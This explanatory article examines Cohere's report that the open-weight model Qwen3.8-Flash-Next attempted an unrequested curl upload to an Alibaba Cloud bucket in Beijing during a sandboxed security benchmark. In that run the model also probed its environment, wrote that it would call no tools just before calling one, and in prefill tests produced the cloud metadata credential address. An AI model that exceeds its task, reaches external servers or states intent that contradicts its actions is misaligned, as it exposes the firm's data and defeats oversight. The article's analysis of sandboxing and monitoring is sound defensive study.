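# What the Qwen3.8-Flash-Next Beijing upload attempt means for enterprises that self-host open-weight models

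## Why firms run open-weight models on their own servers

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. The upload failed because the model was running in a closed, Cohere-managed test environment with no route to the internet.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights) and run it, though usually without access to its training data. Many firms choose such models because they can run them on hardware or cloud machines they control, which is called self-hosting. The usual alternative is a closed API, where the vendor keeps the weights and the firm sends its text over the internet to the vendor's machines. A firm that self-hosts does not need to send its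 contracts or source code to an outside company, and for many buyers this is the main reason to self-host. Cohere's report put this benefit in doubt for models that can run commands.

### From answering a question to running commands

Suppose a firm has downloaded an open-weight model and wants to use it for help with its supplier contracts. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the download consists of model weights and configuration files, according to Alibaba's description, which Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next* reproduces. The weights are billions of numbers, and the firm can't use them until separate software, called an inference server, loads them. NVIDIA names vLLM and SGLang, both open source, among the inference servers that can run this model.

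Suppose an employee pastes in a contract and asks when it expires. The inference server splits the text into tokens (short fragments of words), uses the weights to calculate which token should come next, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The answer then appears on the employee's screen. If the model had written a command to send the contract to a server abroad, the employee would only have seen an odd line of text. Cornelißen (2026) likewise concludes in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that anyone who uses the model in Cohere's test purely for chat, with no shell and no network, has no acute problem, because the model cannot upload anything.

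Now suppose the firm has four hundred contracts in a folder and wants to avoid pasting them in one at a time. It gives the same model a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. This requires software to connect the model to the shell, and the model and that software together are called an agent. The software first adds a note to the model's input that a shell is available. The model writes a command to list the files in the folder. The software recognises the command as a tool call, which is output to be executed, so it runs the command and adds the file names to the model's input. The model then writes a command to open the first contract, and the loop continues until it has all the dates.

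Giving a model a shell changes what happens to its output but leaves its weights the same. For example, a line that begins with `curl`, a common command for moving files across the web, is harmless text in a chat window. Once the model has a shell, the software runs the line and the machine tries to connect to whatever address it contains. Bartlett (2026) makes the same distinction in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*.

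A careful firm runs an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules, so that a bad command does limited damage. Cohere's sandbox permitted no outgoing traffic, or egress, but sandboxes often have to permit some because an agent that writes software may need to download packages from public sites.

### The belief, and the reasons behind it

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes the belief that if a firm runs the weights on its own servers, "our data can't leave the building and our systems are secure". Cohere calls this idea comforting and thinks it has shaped the adoption of open-weight models by companies and government contractors for nearly two years. The belief combines two claims, one about where data can go and one about security in general, and a firm could accept the first without the second.

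Cohere described the belief in order to attack it, and Franzen (2026) pointed out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that Cohere competes with Alibaba for enterprise customers. But some people outside the dispute hold a similar view. In AFP's *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese*, from December 2025, the consultant Paul Triolo saw no "salient issues" of data security, because companies could build on the models "without any connection to China". Willison (2025) quoted a more careful version from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote that model weights alone cannot reveal anything to their creators.

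Lambert's version is correct for a file, but Cohere's covers a whole installation, including any tools the firm has connected to the model. A reader who accepts the narrower claim can accept the broader one without noticing the difference, particularly if the firm started with a chat assistant and gave it shell access a few months later.

Lambert's main point was that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Chinese open models, even on their own premises and even when the people building the system understand that weights transmit nothing. Lambert attributed this reluctance to the closed training data, without which nobody can conclusively rule out that a model would put a hidden weakness into the code it writes. AFP also reported a commercial worry that sanctions on Alibaba could strand a business that depends on its models.

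*The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) gives data privacy, lower costs and greater control as reasons firms self-host open-weight models. With a closed API, any confidential text in a request leaves the firm, and what happens to it afterwards depends on the vendor's promises and the contract. A firm that runs the model on its own servers doesn't have to send that text to a vendor.

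Cost is the reason with the most numbers behind it. Justin Summerville, an analyst at OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many competing models, told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026). In Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), the start-up Lindy said it pays a tenth as much after moving from Anthropic to the Chinese model DeepSeek. Eugene Cheah, head of the model-hosting company Featherless, compared the choice to buying a Honda when a Ferrari is on sale, because plenty of customers are content to stay one step behind the best. However, these prices are for models that someone else hosts. A firm that self-hosts pays for processors, electricity and staff instead, and whether it saves money depends on how busy it keeps the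 machines.

Holding the weights gives a firm more control over the model. The firm can fine-tune it, or train it further on its own examples, and the vendor cannot withdraw or alter the firm's copy. Nolan (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that the legal AI company Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Governments have a similar motive. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open models, observed that public institutions can adapt open-weight systems to local data under national law, and that running them on domestic hardware reduces reliance on foreign-controlled clouds.

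Firms also self-host because they distrust closed vendors. Cohere describes security chiefs and policymakers as having had a choice between two black boxes, a closed API and a downloaded model. Using the API means sending proprietary code to someone else's cloud and taking the vendor's word that the model is safe, without seeing where its training data came from. The downloaded model "looked like the way out" because a firm that hosts it seems not to need to trust the provider.

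Self-hosting removes the need to trust Alibaba, or any other developer, with the firm's documents, but the firm still relies on how the model behaves. Having the weights gives only limited help with that, because nobody can read through billions of numbers and list what a model will do. Open releases do enable better scrutiny, according to a Stanford study cited by AFP, and Cohere could run its tests on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next because Alibaba had published the weights. But this kind of scrutiny means running the model many times and watching what it does, so rare behaviour can go unnoticed for a long time.

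### How widely firms use Chinese open models

Cohere wrote that thousands of engineering teams have chosen to download and self-host models, and that a growing share of them chose Chinese ones. The two figures it cited as support are real, but neither measures self-hosting by firms.

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year before March 2026, more than any other country's, according to a review that Hugging Face published on 17 March 2026. The review also shows China passing the United States in both monthly and overall downloads. Downloads are a weak sign of use, though. Hugging Face cautioned that automated systems, which may fetch the same files repeatedly, inflate the counts for small models. Small models also make up most downloads. The median size of a downloaded model in 2025 was 406 million parameters, about one 300th of the size of the main model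 in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Models of that size mostly do jobs such as search and tagging, and few firms would let one run shell commands.

The country labels are also incomplete. Over the past four years, about half of all downloads on the site have been of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear national base. Many of these publishers compress or adapt other people's models, so a Qwen model repackaged by a volunteer may not count as Chinese. If so, the 41% figure understates the reach of Chinese weights.

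Cohere also reports that Chinese models handled more than 30% of the traffic on OpenRouter. It links to an article in the trade magazine *CIO*, but the number appears to come from CNBC, whose findings Quartz summarised in July 2026. CNBC found that Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of the tokens used by US companies in every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. Their share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025 and averaged 11% over the twelve months before the surge.

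By October that figure was too low. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites a Bloomberg estimate that Chinese models account for roughly 60% of the tokens US companies use on the platform. Minevich (2026), in *The AI 'death zone' is here*, put the Chinese share of all OpenRouter traffic above 60%. Token share does not measure spending, however, and Nolan found in late August that the shift had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

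When a firm uses a model through OpenRouter, its requests go to a hosting company rather than to the firm's own servers. That company may well be American, since US firms also host Chinese models for others. The OpenRouter numbers are good evidence that businesses want Chinese models and have few qualms about using them, but they don't measure self-hosting. It is much harder to find out how many businesses run a Chinese model in-house, because requests that stay inside a company don't pass through a marketplace that could count them.

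### The model in Cohere's test

Alibaba's Qwen team publicly released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 26 August 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026) gives the planned release time as 11 p.m. in Beijing. Cornelißen dates the model's appearance on Hugging Face to 24 August, which may be the day Alibaba created the page. The team presented the model as a preview so developers could prepare for the coming Qwen4 family.

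The main model has 125 billion parameters. A table of N-gram embeddings, which store information about short sequences of text, adds 51 billion more, so SemiAnalysis puts the total at 176 billion. Only about 6 billion parameters are active for any one token, so the model needs far less computation than its total size suggests, although the machine still has to store all of it. NVIDIA lists a workstation with four of its professional graphics cards among the hardware that can run the model, so a single engineering team could plausibly have its own copy outside the company's data centre, perhaps without its security staff knowing.

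NVIDIA says the model is intended for agentic coding, document processing and workflows that rely on tools. In agentic coding, the model writes and runs software through a shell, much as in the contract example above, so executing commands on a firm's machines is an ordinary use of this model.

The weights come under the Qwen Community License, version 1.0, according to the model's Hugging Face page. This is Alibaba's own licence, not a standard open-source one, though news reports often call the model open source. *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the licence may not qualify for the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act, which spares providers of openly licensed models some of their duties.

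By 27 October 2026, two months after the release, Cornelißen had counted more than three million downloads from Hugging Face. The caution about automated downloads applies here too, so the number of organisations running the model is certainly far smaller. But the count excludes the many compressed versions and coding variants Cornelißen mentions, which have their own download pages.

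## What Cohere recorded in its test

Cohere recorded the upload attempt while running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next through CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that tests AI agents on the kind of work security analysts do. In this defensive task, Cohere asked the model for a rule that would detect someone downloading a script with `curl` and then running it.

A detection rule is a search that security software runs over a record of activity on a firm's machines. Suppose an intruder gets into an office server, uses `curl` to save a script in `/tmp` (a folder for temporary files), and then runs the script. Neither step is suspicious alone; engineers, for example, download files with `curl` all day. A useful rule therefore looks for `curl` writing a file into `/tmp` and something on the same machine running that file soon afterwards. The finished rule is a few lines of text.

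### The commands

In the run that Cohere reported, the model did not write the rule. According to Cornelißen, it instead listed the contents of `/tmp`, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and read the machine's DNS settings, which determine where the machine looks up the numeric address behind a web name. It then issued a `curl -X PUT` command that would have sent a short test string to a bucket on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing. A bucket is a named container for files in cloud storage that anyone with the right permissions can reach through a web address. The model also checked whether the upload had worked, according to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026).

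PUT is the web's instruction for storing something at an address. The malware in the task used `curl` to download a file, so the model chose the same program for an upload.

In sequence, the commands resemble the early stages of a data theft, in which an intruder looks for files, finds a way to send them and tests the route. An engineer trying something out on an unfamiliar machine might well begin with the same three checks, and only the upload is hard to explain as ordinary preparation.

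The upload's contents were harmless. Franzen notes that the command carried a fixed test string and included neither the directory listing nor the DNS information that the model had just collected. Cohere's summary calls the payload a "diagnostic file", which could suggest that it described the machine. If the request had got through, it would have revealed the sender's internet address to the receiving server and shown that the machine could make outside connections, but it would not have sent any of the machine's files.

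### The reasoning trace

Before it acts, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next writes out its working as text, which researchers call a reasoning trace. Just before the upload attempt, the model wrote that it would not call any tools, but it then called one.

The model's false statement about tools seems more likely to have come from confusion than from deceit. An attempt to mislead readers would be alarming, and one trace can't rule it out. The title of Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) suggests concealment, but the upload command was in plain text and Cohere's logs recorded it, so the false statement hid very little. Cornelißen, citing *The Register*, reports that the model also referred to an earlier conversation that had never taken place. A model that invents a conversation has probably lost track of its situation, and the statement about tools may have come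 from the same confusion.

The model generates its reasoning and its commands in the same way, one token at a time, which makes the mismatch between them less strange. Writing "I will not use tools" makes a tool call less likely but doesn't prevent one, and the surrounding software doesn't normally check the commands against the reasoning.

Cohere concluded that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary", which holds whatever caused the upload. Some firms may plan to supervise agents by reading their reasoning or having a second model read it. In this case, such a supervisor would have read that no tool call was coming. Cornelißen considers this finding almost more important than the upload and advises teams to check the actual tool call.

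### How rare the behaviour was

Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000 in its tests. When it reran the prompt, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

The clean second run is only weak evidence that the same prompt will not cause another upload. Software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can lead to different commands. Even if this prompt caused an upload one time in ten, a second run would be clean nine times in ten. The clean run does show that the prompt does not always cause an upload.

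A rate this low still matters for a firm that runs agents at scale. Cohere gave the example of a service that handles 10 million agent turns a week, where a turn is one round of the agent's loop. At a rate of at most one such call per 100,000 turns, the service could see up to 100 a week. Most firms are much smaller. If 200 engineers each ran an agent for 250 turns a day, five days a week, they would produce 250,000 turns a week and at most two or three such calls.

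A firm that tries the model on 10,000 calls before adopting it would probably see no upload attempts. If the rate is exactly one in 100,000 and the calls are independent, the chance that all 10,000 are clean is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905, so the firm has roughly a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. For a rate *p* and *n* calls, the chance of at least one upload attempt is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The firm would need about 300,000 calls to raise that chance to 95%.

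| Calls in the trial | Chance of seeing it if the rate is 1 in 100,000 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If a typical task takes an agent twenty calls, a trial of 10,000 calls covers 500 tasks, which would be a fairly thorough evaluation for most buyers. A trial of 300,000 calls covers 15,000 tasks. To notice the one bad command among them, someone would also have to log every command and search the logs.

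The published rate of "fewer than one in 100,000" is an upper bound. The actual rate could be one in 150,000 or one in several million, so the 100 calls a week in Cohere's example is also a maximum.

The bound is only approximate. If Cohere's figure rests on a single upload attempt, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one fortieth of the observed rate to about five and a half times it. The figure is also an average over the company's own tests, and the attempt Cohere described came in a task about `curl`. If that subject helped trigger the behaviour, an agent that reads supplier contracts might never do anything similar, while one that mainly writes security rules might do it more often than the average suggests.

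### What Cohere released

Developers on X began criticising the evidence within hours. After a request from Clément Delangue, co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, Cohere published the dataset `CohereLabs/10-2026-qwen-investigation-traces` there. It contains one trace of the model's output, its token IDs and a script for reproducing part of the work.

Token IDs are the numbers a model produces, which software then converts into text. Because the model's weights are public, an outsider can load them, feed in the same token IDs and calculate how likely the model was to choose each one. People would have reason to doubt the trace if the model assigned the upload command an extremely low probability at that point, but a probability that was only somewhat low would be decent evidence that the model could have written it. Neither result would show how often the model does this without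 help.

Cornelißen points out that the trace ends before the result of the upload call. Outsiders can read the command but not the machine's response, so they have only Cohere's word that the connection failed. Cohere has little reason to mislead anyone about this, since a successful upload would have made a more damaging story. The missing result also makes it harder to assess the model's reported check on whether the upload had worked. That check may have been part of the same command, because `curl` can print the server's reply.

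A single trace can't confirm the rate either. Outsiders would need the total number of calls and a record of every attempt. The script doesn't provide these, because it only has the model continue a text from a point shortly before the web address and never executes a command.

### Was the model testing its rule?

Several of the critics on X thought the model was doing its job. The engineer Vishal Singh called Cohere's article a "horrible blog post" and argued that the model had followed its instructions, since the task was about `curl`. The owner of an account named "developing valhalla", who writes detection rules for a living, called the matter a "nothingburger" and described a normal working method in which an analyst first carries out a harmless version of the suspicious activity to establish a baseline, and later checks whether the rule catches it.

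Kostas, whose X profile describes work in cybersecurity, similarly suggested that the model may have imitated the activity to look at the resulting logs. Kostas still thought the upload was unnecessary and potentially unsafe, and objected only to the inference that it was malicious. Some X users also proposed attaching a note with the same explanation to Cohere's announcement.

The testing explanation fits the early commands well. The malicious script would land in `/tmp`, so it makes sense to look there, and to check that the machine has `curl` before trying to imitate a `curl` download. If the model was taking a baseline, it would run the test before writing the rule, which would explain why the trace contains an upload but no rule.

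It fits the upload poorly. Franzen objects that Cohere asked for a rule to detect a download followed by execution, but the model attempted an upload. An upload puts no new file in `/tmp` and runs no script, so the logs would contain nothing for the rule to match. To test the rule, the model could have fetched a harmless script from the same machine and run it.

The explanation also doesn't account for the destination, since an engineer running a test would normally pick a local address or a placeholder. Nor did the model mention a test in its reasoning trace, as might have been expected if it was planning one. The model may have set out to test something and done it badly, but that wouldn't explain why it chose a bucket in Beijing.

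### A habit left over from training

Adam Karvonen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Truthful AI, called the affair overblown and guessed that the upload was a training artifact, an unintended habit left over from training. Cohere accepts that this is possible. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that Cohere mentioned data from the model's training environments that nobody had cleaned out. According to Franzen, Cohere also thought the model might have learned to make network requests from examples involving third-party tools.

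Such a habit could arise without anyone planning it. Developers train agentic models partly by letting them attempt many tasks in sandboxes and adjusting the weights so that successful sequences of commands become more likely. If some of those sandboxes ran on Alibaba's cloud and the model had to store its results in a bucket to complete a task, many successful attempts would include upload commands. Training would strengthen those commands along with everything else in the attempts, including the bucket's address. The model might then occasionally repeat an old upload command when a customer's task looks similar enough. Cornelißen sketches a mechanism of this kind and says that many people find it the natural explanation.

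This explanation covers more of the facts than the testing explanation does. Alibaba would plausibly train a model on its own cloud, so one would expect an Alibaba address. Engineers might put a fixed test string in a script to check that storage works. The behaviour would be rare because the model would fall back on the old pattern only in an unusual context. Even the invented conversation fits to some extent, if the model was behaving as though it were in the middle of another session.

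Eugene Cheah of Featherless asked whether the same suspicion would be justified if a future Cohere model learned from its own training environment and then wrote code that pointed back there, with no other evidence against it. Cheah isn't neutral either, since Featherless makes its money by hosting models. Many other developers compared the upload to an American model trying to send data to S3, Amazon Web Services' widely used storage service.

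The comparison with S3 is a good reply to the claim that an Alibaba address proves bad intent, but not to the security concern, because a firm wouldn't want an American model uploading its files to an unapproved S3 bucket either. Franzen notes that a habit learned by accident can still cause harm when an agent has access to company systems. If the model learned to upload a test string, it might also have learned to upload a results file, which could contain confidential data on a customer's machine. Cohere did not report such an upload.

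The main weakness of the artifact explanation is that it remains a guess. Karvonen presented it as one, and people outside Alibaba cannot search the training data for the address. It also doesn't rule out the testing explanation. The model may have tried a `curl` command because of the task, then filled in an address memorized during training. This combination accounts for both the early commands and the destination, and it is probably the most plausible reading of the evidence so far.

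### Could someone have designed it?

The other possibility Cohere raised was that somebody built the behaviour in deliberately. Cornelißen writes that there is no evidence for this, and nothing Cohere reported about the run requires that explanation.

A developer could in principle do this deliberately, by training the model on examples in which it behaves normally most of the time and makes an outside connection only under a particular condition. Buyers would have trouble finding the condition because their own tests might never trigger it. A low observed rate could therefore result from either deliberate design or an accident.

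The harmless payload doesn't rule out deliberate design either. Someone building a hidden channel might want the model to check that a connection works before sending anything valuable, and the model reportedly did check the result. But an ordinary storage test would look the same. Stronger evidence of a hidden channel would be a trigger that reliably set off uploads, or a payload containing data from the machine, and Cohere's report of the run includes neither.

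The destination is also weak evidence that the upload attempt was deliberate. Alibaba Cloud rents storage to outside customers, so the bucket may not belong to the team that made the model, and Cohere has not established who, if anyone, controlled it. The bucket may not even have existed at the time. A developer trying to hide a channel would also have had good reason to avoid an address that points so obviously to its own company.

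Some public statements went further than this evidence supports. Constantin quotes Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, as warning that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". One case is strictly enough to justify "may", but Cohere's case involved only one Qwen model. Franzen points out that the report does not show that every Qwen deployment behaves this way. It also does not show that Alibaba received any customer's secrets or that the Chinese government directed the behaviour.

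### Cohere's commercial interest

Cohere had more to gain from this story than an ordinary competitor. It sells its models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI", roughly meaning AI that a country or company can run without depending on a foreign supplier. Buyers who want that control are also the most likely to consider running a free Chinese model on their own servers. If they come to distrust Chinese weights, Cohere is an obvious alternative. In the same article, Cohere promoted its security practices and called on governments to set requirements for where models come from.

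Cohere has also benefited from worries about American suppliers. BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* reported in June 2026 that potential customers had shown more interest in Cohere after the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that enterprises and governments wanted control over a predictable set of technology. Doubts about either Chinese or American AI are therefore good for Cohere's sales.

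This interest is a stronger reason to look closely at which results Cohere chose to publish than to think it invented the upload attempt. Anybody can download the same weights and examine the trace, so Cohere would run a real risk of being caught in a fabrication. Selective publication is harder for outsiders to detect. Franzen notes that Cohere has not published equivalent results for its own models, for American open models such as Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, or for other Chinese families such as DeepSeek and Kimi. Without those results, a buyer cannot tell whether Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is unusually prone to this behaviour or is simply the model whose test Cohere wrote about. A buyer who switched to a Cohere model because of the report would be assuming that Cohere's model is less prone to it.

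The wording of Cohere's summary also calls for some caution. It opened with the attempt to reach Beijing and the broken statement about tools. Opening with the low rate, the clean second run and the harmless payload would also have been accurate, but would have worried readers much less.

### Alibaba's response

Alibaba had not commented publicly by 27 October, the day after Cohere's report. Cornelißen wrote that the company had not answered requests from VentureBeat and *The Register*, and AsiaOne reported that it was not immediately available outside regular business hours. VentureBeat published Franzen's article after three in the morning Beijing time, so the lack of comment on the first day means little.

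Alibaba could answer some of the open questions more easily than anyone else. It can search its training data and sandbox settings for the bucket's name, and Alibaba Cloud may have records of whether a customer ever registered that name. A match with an old training environment would strongly support the artifact explanation, especially if Alibaba published enough of the material for others to check. A denial without evidence would add very little because outsiders could not verify it.

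## What Cohere's follow-up experiments measured

Cohere could not learn much about the upload attempt by rerunning the same task, because behaviour that appears in fewer than one call in 100,000 might not recur for a very long time. Instead, the company wrote the beginning of a network command for the model and tallied how the model completed it, a method called prefill. This method produced the largest percentages in Cohere's report, but they do not measure how often the model misbehaves.

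### How a prefill test works

A model calculates its next token the same way no matter who wrote the earlier ones. In a prefill test, researchers write the first part of the model's output themselves, then record how the model continues it.

Suppose a researcher gives a model that answers job applications the opening "Thank you for your application. Unfortunately," and samples 200 continuations. Nearly all will be rejections, because little else can follow "Unfortunately". The researcher can learn how the model rejects people, such as whether it gives a reason or invites them to apply again. But the share of rejections doesn't show how often the model would reject people if it wrote the whole letter, because the researcher supplied that word.

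According to Cornelißen, in Cohere's version the researchers gave the model the start of its own trace and an unfinished shell command, then had it complete the line hundreds of times at each step. Constantin says Cohere was looking for the trigger. Making small changes to the command is a sensible way to find one, because if adding a single option makes Alibaba addresses much more common, that option is part of the trigger.

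### The percentages

In 23% to 36% of the continuations, the model wrote 169.254.169.254, an internal address that cloud machines fetch their settings from. The range probably reflects variation from step to step.

Cohere then added `-o`, the `curl` option that saves a download to disk. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* quotes Cohere's sentence on the result, and its numbers match those in Constantin's article. The watchlist in the table below is the set of hosts (named machines on the internet) that Cohere was looking for.

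| Share of continuations that contained | Without `-o` | With `-o` |
|---|---|---|
| a web address | 4% | 92% |
| a host on Cohere's watchlist | 0.5% | 23% |

Much of the jump from 4% to 92% comes from how `curl` works. A line that starts with `curl` may only check which version is installed, which needs no address. A line that tells `curl` to save a download must include the address to download from, so the save option, like "Unfortunately" in the letter, leaves few other ways to finish the line.

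The watchlist figures are more informative because nothing about `-o` favours one host over another, but most of their rise came from the model writing more web addresses of every kind. If both rows count all continuations, as the wording suggests, watchlist hosts made up roughly one eighth of the addresses without the option (0.5 out of 4) and one quarter with it (23 out of 92). Of the 46-fold rise in the watchlist figure, a factor of 23 came from the extra addresses and a factor of two from a change in which addresses the model chose.

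That factor of two is uncertain. With hundreds of samples per step, 0.5% is between one and five continuations, so one more or one fewer could have changed the ratio substantially. The 23% is much more reliable. With 300 samples, for example, its 95% margin of error would be about five percentage points.

The metadata address appeared in at least 23% of continuations, yet only 4% contained a web address before Cohere added `-o`. Either the metadata results came from different unfinished commands, or Cohere did not count the internal address as a web address. In both cases, adding the percentages together would be a mistake.

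The most common host on the watchlist was an Alibaba file proxy, a server that relays files for other machines, rather than the Beijing bucket from the original run. A command with `-o` downloads a file, whereas the original command tried to upload one. The experiment therefore produced a related behavior but did not reproduce the upload attempt.

The file proxy's name begins with "routify", which InsiderLLM identifies as the name of Alibaba's internal gateway for routing requests to models. The proxy isn't among the three gateway addresses listed in Alibaba's coding tool, and nothing public ties it to the gateway. Still, the shared name somewhat supports the idea that the model learned the address from training data recorded on Alibaba's systems.

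The model can also produce such addresses without Cohere's cue. InsiderLLM reports that people running Qwen models at home had logged invented Alibaba addresses for two months before Cohere published. A developer who wrote a plug-in to block them recorded 367 attempts by a compressed copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The rate can't be calculated without the total number of commands, but the attempts are evidence against the idea that the addresses appear only when a researcher starts the command.

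### Why the metadata address matters

When a firm rents a machine from AWS, Google Cloud or Azure, the programs on it often need to use the firm's other cloud services, such as a storage bucket of invoices. Keeping a permanent password on the machine would be risky, so the cloud provider issues temporary access keys through the IP address 169.254.169.254, which normally only programs on that machine can reach.

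An agent's shell is one of those programs. If a command fetched the keys, later commands could use them to open anything the machine was allowed to open. A firm that meant to give an agent access to one folder of contracts might also have given it access to the invoices, so Cornelißen advises blocking the address for agents on cloud machines. On a server in the firm's own building, there is usually nothing at that address.

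A plain request would often fail even in the cloud, because Google Cloud and Azure require an extra header and AWS lets customers require a separate token first. These measures mainly protect against outsiders who trick a program into fetching an address for them, and an agent with a full shell can add the header itself.

Cohere interprets the continuations as an attempt to obtain credentials, though Constantin notes that, by Cohere's own account, its sandbox had nothing live to return. The percentages are not enough to support this interpretation. They count every continuation that contains the metadata address, 169.254.169.254, but that address also supplies harmless details such as the machine's name and region, and a program has to request a particular path to get credentials. Cohere's case would be much stronger if it counted only the continuations that requested credentials, and stronger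 still if it showed the model going on to use them.

The model could also have learned to produce this address from ordinary training text. Cloud documentation is full of `curl` commands that contain it, and so is writing about computer security, because intruders use it too. A model completing a `curl` command during a security task might produce the address for that reason alone. "Grab" implies a purpose, which a count of addresses can't show. But if the agent ran a command that fetched the keys, they would be just as exposed whatever the reason.

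### Objections to the method

Cohere's published script never executes a command, and some critics object to this. The omission matters little for counting what the model writes, because the text of a command is complete before any software runs it. But the continuations contacted nothing, so the percentages describe addresses the model wrote, not connections it attempted. The script also leaves out the half of the agent's loop in which the model would receive a reply or an error and might give up, try again or pick another host.

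Cornelißen reports that critics also think the start of a network command may steer the model towards network addresses. The effect of `-o` suggests they are right. Cohere answers that the original upload attempt arose without such a cue. This is a good reply to the suspicion that Cohere induced the upload, but the percentages still depend on the cue.

The trace that Cohere supplied is also a cue, though a less obvious one. Cohere chose it because it had ended in an upload attempt, so every continuation started from circumstances that had already led to the behaviour once. The same unfinished command might give far lower numbers after an ordinary trace, such as one in which a user had asked for a particular spreadsheet. In most office work, the user or a file supplies the address and the model only has to copy it. Writing a detection rule doesn't require a download, so in Cohere's test the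 model probably had to fill in an address from memory.

Cornelißen says the 64 addresses the model generated were also a mixture, including Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders. A model built to report to Alibaba would have little reason to write Amazon's addresses, so the mixture looks more like a model making up destinations from addresses it had seen before. Still, the most frequent destination was an Alibaba Cloud host. Training on Alibaba's own systems would explain that, but so would a deliberate channel to Alibaba that worked unreliably.

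It isn't clear what the 64 counts. At 92%, even 200 continuations would contain about 184 web addresses, so the 64 are probably either distinct addresses or the output of a smaller run. If they are distinct, the list shows how varied the addresses were, but one host could still account for much of the total.

### The missing comparison

The biggest flaw in the design is the lack of results for other models, without which nobody can tell whether 23% to 36% is high. If most models write the metadata address about as often after the same beginning, the result reflects how people use `curl` in the cloud and gives a buyer no reason to prefer another model. But if other models almost never write it, the behavior is peculiar to Qwen.

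A comparison with other models would have needed only a few hundred short continuations per model and no sandbox, and Cohere has its own models to test. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote the supplied trace, and another model might respond differently just because the style is unfamiliar, so a fair comparison would also start from each model's own traces. The watchlist would have to cover every developer's home cloud, or it would miss, for example, a Google model that favoured Google's hosts. Including an earlier Qwen model would be especially useful, because a difference between the two versions would suggest that a change in training caused it.

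Other groups have since run similar tests on other models. Constantin describes a separate offline test in which the model sought more privileges than Cohere had given it, but this result is hard to interpret because Cohere's report includes no comparison.

### What a firm can do with these numbers

Each of Cohere's percentages is the share of continuations of a given beginning that had a particular feature. Franzen points out that the tests measured responses to deliberate cues, so they do not establish how often the model would attempt such connections on its own.

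To estimate how often its own agents would name a watchlist host in this way, a firm would have to know what share of their commands begin like the one Cohere supplied. Call that share *c*, and let *q* be the share of those beginnings that the model completes with a watchlist host. The share of all commands that name a watchlist host in this way is then *c* × *q*. If *q* is Cohere's 23% and one command in 1,000 begins this way, about one in 4,300 will name a watchlist host. If only one in a million does, the figure is about one in 4.3 million. Cohere supplied the beginning every time, which set *c* to 100%, so its experiment did not measure *c* in normal use. The right *q* for an office agent is also uncertain, because its traces will look very different from the one Cohere selected.

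The percentages are useful mainly as a guide to where to look, because they show that the model can supply an Alibaba address when a command needs one and the task doesn't provide it. A firm can search its own logs for such cases by listing the download commands whose address appears in neither the user's request nor the files the agent has read.

A firm can also use prefill to check a change to the model. Suppose its engineers fine-tune Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to stop it writing these addresses, then repeat Cohere's test, and the watchlist share falls from 23% to almost nothing. A few hundred continuations would be enough to show that the training had worked for that prefilled beginning, though the model might still write them after a different one. To estimate how often the model writes unapproved addresses in the firm's own work, the firm would have to run complete tasks without prefill and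 count those addresses among all the commands.

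## How the sandbox stopped the upload

The upload to Beijing failed because Cohere's sandbox had no connection to the internet. Constantin quotes the company as writing that the sandbox "had no route out, so the request died at the container wall". A container is a common kind of sandbox.

### The path of an upload

`curl` goes through several steps before it uploads any data. Suppose an engineer on an ordinary office laptop runs a command like the model's, which contains a short test string and the hostname of a storage bucket. InsiderLLM reports that the hostname in Cohere's test included `oss-cn-beijing`, Alibaba's label for its storage service in Beijing.

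`curl` first looks up the name's numeric address on a DNS server. The laptop then checks its routing table, which lists the network connection to use for each range of addresses. An office laptop normally has a catch-all entry that sends outside traffic to the office router. Next, `curl` exchanges a few messages with the server to open a connection, and also sets up encryption if the URL begins with `https`. `curl` sends the request and the test string only after these steps. Finally, the server replies with confirmation that it has stored the file, or the reason it hasn't.

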